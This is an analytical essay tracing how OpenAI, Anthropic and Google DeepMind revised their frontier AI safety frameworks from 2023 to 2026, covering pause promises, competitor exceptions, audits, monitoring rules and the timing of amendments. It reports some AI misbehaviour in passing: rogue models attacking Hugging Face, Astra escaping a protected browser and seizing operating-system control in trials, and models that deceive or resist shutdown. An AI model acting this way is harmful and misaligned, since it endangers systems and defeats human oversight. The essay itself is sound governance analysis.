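The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what already exists. If a rival let anyone download a model that gives novices detailed help with making a pathogen, a terrorist whom OpenAI turned away could use that model instead. Strict checks on OpenAI's customers would then stop few attacks while still keeping out many honest biologists, so OpenAI might relax them.

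That holds only if the two models are close substitutes. If OpenAI's model is more accurate or easier to use, wider access to it could still make an attack more likely. The first condition is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI makes the assessment itself. The third condition gives little protection if the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would be more protective. If every careful developer adopted the same exception, they could not undercut one another indefinitely, but they could all end up only slightly safer than the most reckless developer.

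In the change log, OpenAI describes this as clarifying its focus on marginal risk, but it loosens the framework because it permits something that the beta did not. OpenAI also did not specify in advance how large its adjustment would be.

OpenAI may also be able to avoid the conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses any model's safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. That part of the framework does not mention public acknowledgement. A rival's release could therefore make the group more willing to accept weak safeguards without OpenAI invoking the exception.

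### Tests, audits and drills

In the beta, OpenAI promised to test its models during training often enough to catch any significant change in capability, including whenever effective compute (processing power adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. The only tests Version 2 guarantees are the automated ones before release. It requires tests during training only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage, and OpenAI chooses when to run them.

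OpenAI said it now released improved models more often, sometimes without much new training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. That is a good reason to test at release but a poor reason to test less during training, since automated tests are easy to repeat. The change loosened the rules, but OpenAI partly made up for this by extending them to powerful AI agents that it uses only internally.

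Outside audits became optional in Version 2. Under the beta, independent experts would audit OpenAI's test results at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group. Version 2 provides for outside testing only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. The change log does not mention this change or the end of the rule about doubled compute, but it is presented as a list of "key changes" rather than a complete list.

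The beta version of the framework recommended safety drills at least once a year. OpenAI says it "deprioritized" them in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. But a drill tests the company's staff, and might show that nobody on duty overnight had the authority to shut down a training run. Red-teaming a model is unlikely to reveal that, so this change also loosened the framework.

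OpenAI has since reintroduced outside checks in another form. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate the company's safeguards, monitoring systems and model alignment. These evaluations may prove more valuable than the audits promised in 2023, but they are a separate programme that the 2025 framework would not oblige OpenAI to continue.

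### The advisory group's written powers

OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in the beta and gave it more to do in version 2.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing members | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership | Looser |
| Length of service | One year, with reappointment possible | The same | None |
| Defining dangers | Assesses changes that staff propose | Also approves the account of how each danger could lead to severe harm | Tighter |
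| Which models the rules cover | Not stated | The group decides unclear cases | Tighter |
| Releases | Recommends | Recommends, after reviewing reports on capabilities and safeguards | Clearer |
| Power to block a decision | None | None | None |
| Informing the board | Monthly reports and other documents, without the board having to ask | The board's safety committee has "visibility" and can require reports | Looser |

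The group's strongest power is deciding whether the framework applies to a model. If managers argued that a new model was only a minor update and needed no review, the group could decide that the rules applied. But both versions of the framework state that the group cannot "filibuster", so OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, can decide without it.

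Under the beta framework, a worrying test result would have reached OpenAI's directors in the next monthly report, whether or not they knew to ask. Under version 2, they have to suspect a problem or rely on management to tell them. OpenAI did give employees a little more protection by promising to track and investigate any concern they raised about breaches of the framework.

### Who may amend the framework

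Under the beta version of the framework, any team could propose an amendment. The proposal had to include the new wording and a summary of the evidence for and against the change. The Safety Advisory Group assessed the proposal, leadership decided whether to adopt it, and the board could reverse the decision.

Version 2 keeps the last three steps but loosens the process, because it neither says who may propose a change nor requires any evidence against it. It also tightens the process slightly by requiring OpenAI to review the framework at least once a year. The first review was due by April 2026, but OpenAI did not have to publish it. A month after that deadline, OpenAI (2026) wrote only that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

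Since leadership can act without the advisory group, the chief executive could apparently amend the framework alone, unless the board stepped in. Neither version requires public notice or a waiting period for amendments, or stops OpenAI from changing a threshold while its staff are testing a model against it. OpenAI could even use an ordinary amendment to remove the competitor exception's requirement of public acknowledgement. Outsiders would learn of the amendment when the company published the new text, as it did in 2025.

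### What OpenAI announced in 2026

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached Critical, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) stated, "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework". OpenAI wanted to unify its safeguards across training and deployment and to better account for future models.

Axios and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* both reported this as a rewrite already under way. OpenAI's post does not use the word "rewrite", but reporters may have heard it at a briefing they attended that day. Both outlets added that most of the framework dated from 2023, which is true of its basic structure and much of its decision-making process, but not of its categories, its method of judging safeguards or the competitor exception.

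By then, OpenAI had imposed stricter rules on its researchers. It required automated monitoring for any reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or evaluation that used tools, if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It monitored all use of Astra with tools. If the system flagged a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI said the monitoring took about 20% of the computing power used by the work being monitored. The Next Web described this as a fifth of the machine, which is a larger amount unless OpenAI monitors everything it runs.

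These rules go beyond version 2, which treats monitoring as one possible safeguard among several. They would also have applied to the model that attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI had adopted them earlier and rated the model correctly. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody had been monitoring that model because the company had underestimated it. But OpenAI announced the rules in a blog post, and until it adds them to the framework, it can relax them without even the framework's light amendment process.

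On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power companies make to show that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called the safety case an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

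This would tighten the requirements considerably. Version 2 requires reports before release, when a company has already paid for training and wants to sell the result. A safety case would come while stopping was still relatively cheap. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but considered it "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full. OpenAI wrote that it was working on "a framework to codify these practices", but that sentence doesn't make clear whether it meant a new Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

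OpenAI's post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. The post's wording that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group is weaker than the 2025 text, which guarantees the group a review before every covered release.

OpenAI may have meant only that the group would not look at every minor decision, since reviews at every stage produce many more decisions than reviews before release. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, however, uses similarly soft language. Under it, recommendations from the group and from outside experts inform OpenAI's decision to accept a model's remaining risks, but only "as available and appropriate". If the next version of the Preparedness Framework adopts either phrase for releases, the group will lose its guaranteed review, the main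 thing the 2025 text gives it.

A blog post does not amend the framework, so the stricter wording should still apply. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. It was still using the framework's levels on 5 November, when it rated another model Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

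## Changes to the frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has replaced its framework once since 2023. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and called one revision a "comprehensive rewrite".

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, to define the next level of danger before building a model at the current one, and to protect its models from theft to a stated standard. By May 2025 it had dropped the promise about defining levels and narrowed the one about theft. In version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, it withdrew the general promise to pause and kept only narrower promises that depend on what its competitors are doing. It also began to publish much more about the risks of its models.

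### The promises of 2023

Anthropic (2023) based version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered models of the time, such as Claude 2. ASL-3 would cover a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

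Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build a model but could not meet its safety requirements. It also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause".

To pause in time, Anthropic had to notice danger early. It planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to design the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should give a warning from 100 units onwards. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, sees no warning, and tests it again at 396. The second test should give the warning late, but while the model is still well short of 600 units.

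After a warning, Anthropic could continue training only if it already had the next level's safeguards. Otherwise it would pause training and check whether the tests had been too cautious. If the tests had not been too cautious, it would not resume until it had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and executives would consider deleting them.

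Anthropic did not define ASL-4 in 2023 because it knew too little about models that powerful. It promised that it would define ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model. The pause depended on this promise, since without a definition nobody could tell when a model had reached ASL-4.

The ASL-3 security standard required that non-state attackers be "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and that states be unable to steal them without significant expense.

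Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made one exception, for an emergency in which someone such as a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its rules substantially, but only after consulting governments, and it would make its case in public as far as possible.

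### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It mainly changed how Anthropic would find out whether a model was dangerous.

In 2023 Anthropic specified some tests and pass marks in advance. On autonomy, for example, a model would set off the warning if it completed at least half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, with ten attempts at each task. Under version 2.0, Anthropic instead had to make a convincing case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It argued that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too strict, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The change removed a number that outsiders could check, but it also put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to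 treat a model as dangerous if it could not make the case.

Anthropic also raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six and removed the sixfold buffer. In its log of changes, Anthropic reported that it had broken both rules in the policy's first year, finishing one round of tests three days late and, in one field, not designing its tests to establish the buffer. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, and it judged that none had made its models meaningfully less safe. But it responded to the first two by relaxing the rules it had broken, when it could have recorded the three-day delay and kept the three-month limit.

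The promise to pause had become more detailed by version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If these would not work, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguards it lacked. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until it had met the security standard. Anthropic expected to need the harshest of these restrictions only rarely. It had earlier promised to arrange its finances for a pause, but now promised only to hold rehearsals and "set expectations with internal stakeholders".

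Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) dropped the promise to define each level in advance. Anthropic explained that keeping it would "add unnecessary complexity" because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and a model might become expert in biology long before it could do AI research. Instead, Anthropic would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards, and would describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

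The reason is sensible, but the new deadline comes later, when the company knows more about what the safeguards will cost it. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025, it had done roughly half of what it promised in 2023. It had described two abilities that would call for ASL-4, but had not detailed what ASL-4 would require, leaving most of that for "a future update".

Anthropic narrowed the security standard in version 2.2, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. The exclusion therefore applied even to an engineer who had no link to any government but could request temporary access.

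Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological danger it was guarding against came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. In its view, they would more probably get one through a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model past its safeguards, than through theft. But one thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model and pass it to any number of people. The change was logged as "a minor revision" to a footnote, but it meant that the standard no longer covered the people with the easiest access to the weights.

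The standard had also come to require less protection against theft by governments. In 2023, it aimed to ensure that any state trying to steal an ASL-3 model would face significant expense. Version 2.2 excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and covered only those that attack broadly and without novel methods. Version 2.0 had already revised this part, a change the log describes as clarifying which attackers the standard covered.

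Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework added a footnote, still present in version 2.2, that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause about six months after version 2.0.

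### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic (2026) explained version 3.0 by assessing what its policy had achieved. It said that the need to meet ASL-3 had pushed it to build better classifiers, which are AI systems that screen requests and answers for help with weapons, and that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. It also believed that its example had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks and had helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

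The thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It had similar trouble assessing its models' ability to do AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but found this "increasingly difficult" to establish and more subjective than it would have liked.

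Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. It couldn't make a strong public case while it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and American politics had meanwhile moved towards competitiveness and economic growth.

Anthropic also feared that one company could not meet the requirements of the higher levels alone. As an example, it cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, on protecting model weights. The report described its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". But the strictest security recommendation in Anthropic's new policy is roughly RAND's SL4, one level down. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to protect its most capable models against theft by states and had said that more might be necessary, but it had not promised SL5. SL4 may also be out of reach for a company acting alone, but Anthropic's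 explanation does not show that it is.

The central argument of version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

A pause removes the risk that Anthropic's next model would have added, but also whatever Anthropic would have done, by staying at the front, to make other developers' models safer. The pause helps only if the risk it removes is greater than the protection it gives up. This is a reasonable way to think about the problem, but both amounts are guesses, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high estimate of its good influence. A company that had paused could also still do safety research on its existing models.

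Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It thought it likely enough to prepare for.

### When Anthropic would still delay a model

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains a few promises that depend on competitors. The table assumes that Anthropic has a very powerful model and inadequate safeguards.

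| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors at this level have strong safeguards | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
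| A competitor at or near this level has weak safeguards | Stop, or lower the requirement and acknowledge the danger | No promise to delay |
| Unclear evidence about competitors | Stop until the safeguards are ready | No clear promise; Anthropic uses its "best judgment" |

The bottom two rows matter most, since several companies are building models of similar ability and each hides much of what it is doing. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The old policy required Anthropic to stop even if it was unsure about its competitors, but the new one usually lets it continue in that case. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it may pause in other circumstances too, which any company can do without a policy, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

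The promises to delay also cover only models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, an industry normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

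Anthropic has changed the wording of this test twice since February. In April it clarified that the test refers to progress in AI as a whole, not the productivity of individual researchers. In July it decided that the test would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while something else slowed it down by as much, for instance if AI doubled the pace and a chip shortage halved it. Anthropic reasons that the two effects might continue to cancel out, so there would be no runaway acceleration. But when the shortage ended, a company in that position could pass the threshold with little warning.

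Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, against people with basic training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. This promise now holds whatever competitors do, whereas version 2.2 would have let Anthropic lower those protections if a competitor behaved recklessly. For the most capable models, however, protection against theft by states has changed from a requirement on Anthropic to a recommendation for the industry. The industry recommendations also include protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, which version 2.2 never required. In this area, Anthropic itself promises only to fund and complete ambitious security research projects.

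### What roadmaps and risk reports supply

Anthropic credited the old policy with acting as a "forcing function", meaning that teams had to finish difficult safety work because a launch depended on it. The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, is supposed to replace some of that pressure. Anthropic will report whether it has met the goals. One is to find weaknesses in its safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Another is to keep central records of all important AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

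The goals are "not hard commitments", and no launch depends on them. Anthropic will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is going to miss it. By early April 2026 it had met two goals, both among the easier ones. It had started the security research projects and written an internal report on how changes in data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first of these goals with more detailed goals for the projects.

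Risk reports are the more substantial addition. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models, including powerful ones it uses only internally, and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as risky. If it relies on competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead, it must also publish what it knows about their safeguards, how this affected its decision, and what it has done to press for regulation.

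The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Neither had this power under version 2.2. This is the best safeguard in the new policy, because it lets people outside management refuse in the situation where Anthropic no longer promises to stop. However, it is weaker than a rule to stop, and whether it applies depends on management's own account of the competition.

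Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Since version 3.2, the trust has been able to ask for a review at any time, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers see almost everything and may publish their criticisms. They have 30 days to comment and may finish after the board has decided, though Anthropic has said it may later require them to finish first.

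Employees are another check. Version 3.4 guarantees the full report to at least 200 of them, and the others receive a version with minimal cuts. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received the full report. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It has also improved the procedure for reporting breaches of the policy by letting staff go to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

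### The case against version 3.0

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, gave version 3.0 qualified support in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its researchers welcomed the roadmap and the risk reports but noted that both still depend largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it would not follow in practice.

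A more serious objection is that Anthropic didn't need to withdraw the promise to deal with the problem it described. Version 2.2 already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was reckless, and by Anthropic's own account no competitor had yet forced that choice. It could have kept the promise and used the exception if a competitor did force it. Anthropic would then have had to say publicly that the danger was serious and that it was going ahead anyway, and the prospect of that embarrassment gave it a useful reason to look hard for another way.

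Anthropic answered that it had to act before it reached the higher levels. It said it could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. This argument has force, because a promise that the company expects to break falsely reassures the public and may lead legislators to think they need not act. Anthropic could also always amend the old promise, so it was never as firm as it looked.

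Anthropic also still faces much of the embarrassment, because a risk report that relies on competitors' behaviour must include similar admissions. But the objection holds in the most important case, when nobody can tell how close the competitors are. The exception in version 2.2 applied only if a particular competitor had passed a threshold without protection or was about to do so. Anthropic could have made that exception clearer or easier to use and still kept stopping as the default.

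### Who must approve an amendment

Anthropic announced with version 1.0 in 2023 that the board must approve any change after consulting the trust, and this basic rule has stayed the same since. Later versions specify that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. Anthropic's procedure is stricter than OpenAI's, which does not require the board's approval.

The trust has a right to be consulted about the policy that requires risk reports, but it cannot block an amendment to it. A trial's monitoring committee, by contrast, has to agree to its charter. The trust can veto the choice of a reviewer for a single risk report. It also elects directors, who vote on amendments, but its appointees did not become a majority of the board until April 2026, two months after version 3.0 took effect.

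Anthropic's board follows the same procedure for every change, however large. In 2023 the company expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a new level, and reserved any substantial loosening for an extreme emergency. But it did not require a larger majority or a waiting period for big changes, so the board could withdraw the promise to pause through the same procedure as a minor correction.

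Anthropic's framework now requires slightly less public notice of changes. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish the new text "before any changes take effect". Version 3.4 allows it to publish on the day they take effect.

Anthropic's change log is much more detailed than OpenAI's, and for most small revisions the company also publishes a redline, a copy with every change marked. It lists none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Some changes are easy to miss without a redline, though a redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and to rehearse for emergency scenarios, including a pause in training. Version 3.4 contains neither requirement, and the log does not record their removal. Anthropic may have moved them to its separate documents on legal requirements.

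### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy. The framework set capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training on an existing model. If a model came near a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions. It had not yet decided which safeguards each threshold required.

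The second version, in February 2025, filled much of that gap. Google DeepMind recommended a level of security for each threshold, with the highest for models that could automate AI research. Developers would have to make a safety case, and an internal governance body would have to accept it, before the general release of a model that had reached a misuse threshold. The company also added an approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control.

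In the same revision, Google DeepMind replaced its target intervals for testing with a more general intention to test regularly. It also wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic added a similar condition only a year later, and it set out the situations in which it would still delay. Google DeepMind's condition is vaguer and could apply to almost any safeguard in the framework.

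In September 2025, the third version of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its list. Google DeepMind also said more about models that might resist correction or shutdown, and extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Such models could do harm before any public release. These additions widened what the company looks for, but because it may wait for its competitors, it could still find a danger and not act on it.

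### Which way the revisions run

Both companies have loosened some rules and tightened others. Anthropic has mostly loosened its rules on when it must pause and how secure its most capable models must be, and mostly tightened those on what it must disclose and who may examine it. Most of the tightening came in version 3.0 or later. Google DeepMind's framework now covers more dangers and includes more procedures, but the company had promised less to begin with. Counting the changes in each direction would be misleading, because Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause outweighs several small improvements in reporting.

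| Version | Date | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause, to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and to meet a security standard | Starting point |
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a case for safety; removes the sixfold buffer; allows six months between assessments; adds a threshold for AI research and an exception for reckless competitors | Mixed, mostly looser |
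| Anthropic 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for weapons programmes run by states; drops the promise to define the next level in advance | Mixed |
| Anthropic 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the security standard | Looser |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | Withdraws the general promise to pause; adds roadmaps and risk reports | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
| Anthropic 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause | Clarification |
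| Anthropic 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve reviewers | Tighter |
| Anthropic 3.3 | May 2026 | Requires more ability, but less potential damage, before a model reaches the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| Anthropic 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; gives full reports to fewer staff; requires disclosure of cuts to public reports | Mixed, mostly looser |
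| Google DeepMind, first | May 2024 | Sets thresholds in four fields and target intervals for testing | Starting point |
| Google DeepMind, second | February 2025 | Adds security levels, safety cases and deceptive alignment; drops the target intervals; makes adoption depend partly on other developers | Mixed |
| Google DeepMind, third | September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation; extends reviews to some internal use | Tighter |

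## Changing the rules while a decision is pending

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and released its o3 model the next day. A month later, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4. Both companies changed their rules when they already knew a good deal about the model they were about to judge. A drug company that changed its rules late in a trial would have trouble convincing people of the result. AI developers deserve the same distrust only to the extent that the reasons for it apply outside a trial.

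### Why the timing of a change matters

The argument for fixing the rules in advance runs as follows:

1. When a company changes a rule after learning the results, a pass under the new rule tells outsiders less.
2. A safety framework is a rule of this kind, because it links test results to decisions.
3. So the version in force when the company starts testing a model should govern every decision about that model.

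To see why the first step holds, suppose that a company builds 100 models, of which 80 are safe to release and 20 are not. Its rule passes 72 of the safe models and 2 of the unsafe ones, so about 3% of the models it releases are unsafe. Now suppose that whenever a model fails, the company has an even chance of relaxing the rule until the model passes. Of the 26 models that fail, 18 are unsafe. On average, half of the 26 are now released, including 9 unsafe ones, and the unsafe share of released models rises to about 13% (11 out of 87).

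These figures are invented, and the increase would be smaller if the company relaxed its rule mainly for models that really were safe. But outsiders can't check whether it did, so they have to distrust all 87 passes, including the 74 that didn't depend on the change. The company, however, has seen the evidence and may know that the old rule was poor. A late change can therefore improve a decision while making it harder for the public to judge.

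The second step is only partly right. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it wanted the public, governments and other companies to be able to "trust in our adherence to this policy", which is a reason to treat the framework as a promise about how it will decide. But the framework leaves the final decision to holistic judgement, and a late change matters less when a rule is already this flexible. The step holds best for the list of dangers, the thresholds and the safeguards that each threshold requires, which are also the parts that the companies revised in 2025.

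The conclusion also depends on the premise that informing outsiders is worth sometimes applying a rule the company no longer believes in. That is usually true for a drug trial, because its main purpose is to convince other people. An AI developer tests a model partly to decide for itself whether to release it, so it could reasonably care more about getting the answer right than about proving that it did.

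The starting date is also hard to choose. A trial has a clear point before anyone has compared the groups, but an AI developer has no equivalent, because one model's results help predict the next model's and staff may use a model for weeks before anyone formally tests it. The first test under the framework is a convenient starting date because a company could record it. But staff may already have a good idea of how the model will score by then, so fixing the version on that date would reduce the problem without removing it.

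### The April 2025 framework and o3

OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and invited outside researchers to help test its safety, so testing began while the beta framework was in force. By April, the company knew o3 well enough to use the step up from o1, an earlier model, as version 2's example of a generation's improvement. OpenAI also reported there that "even our most advanced models" could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards.

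The system card for o3, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model, was the first to apply version 2. The Safety Advisory Group found o3 below the High threshold in all three categories that OpenAI now tracked.

The revision tightened some rules and loosened others. The change most likely to matter for o3 was that OpenAI no longer had to rate a model's powers of persuasion before releasing it. This probably made no difference to the release. In February 2025, OpenAI had rated deep research, a tool built on an early version of o3, as Medium in all four of the beta's categories, and the beta allowed it to release Medium models. The beta would have blocked the finished o3 only if a rating had risen a whole level in about two months.

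That is unlikely, but outsiders can't rule it out because OpenAI published no persuasion rating for the finished model. One more test result would have settled the question, and it should not have been difficult to produce, since OpenAI had already run such tests on earlier models.

The time available for testing may have mattered more than the framework's wording. That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers less than a week to check a major forthcoming model, probably o3. Its sources also claimed, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), that OpenAI now ran many safety tests on earlier versions of models rather than the released ones. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety. If the sources were right, freezing the framework's version would have done little for o3, because even a stable rule is of limited use if testers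 have no time to apply it or are testing an earlier version of the model.

### Version 2.2 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had even more warning, because it wrote in February 2025, when it released the model before Opus 4, that the next one might well need ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May. It said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need those safeguards but could not rule it out.

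Version 2.2 loosened the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Unlike the change to OpenAI's persuasion rules, this change altered a requirement that the new model had to meet within days.

Anthropic did not say whether its defences would also have met the standard in version 2.1. If so, the change had no effect on the release. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to find temporary measures that gave the same assurance, or hold the model back. Outsiders don't know which was the case, and that uncertainty is a drawback of the late change.

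Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused Anthropic at the time of quietly weakening the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. The dates fit that explanation, but they fit another equally well. Anthropic's security staff may have read the standard closely as they prepared to certify compliance for the first time, and found that it demanded more than they thought the threat justified.

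If version 2.1 had governed Opus 4, Anthropic could still have made its argument about insiders. But it would have had to present that argument as a reason for departing from the standard and say which parts of the standard it had met, so that readers could judge both.

### Astra in August and September 2026

The Astra case began with a dispute about two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, which attacked Hugging Face in July. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) quoted several specialists who thought the attack seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed but conceded that the wording left room for argument. The threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives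 an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered either model Critical.

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new, stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

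OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework and involve outside organisations. It did not publish a new text. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra that it had put on hold.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account complete control. The rollout began on 3 September.

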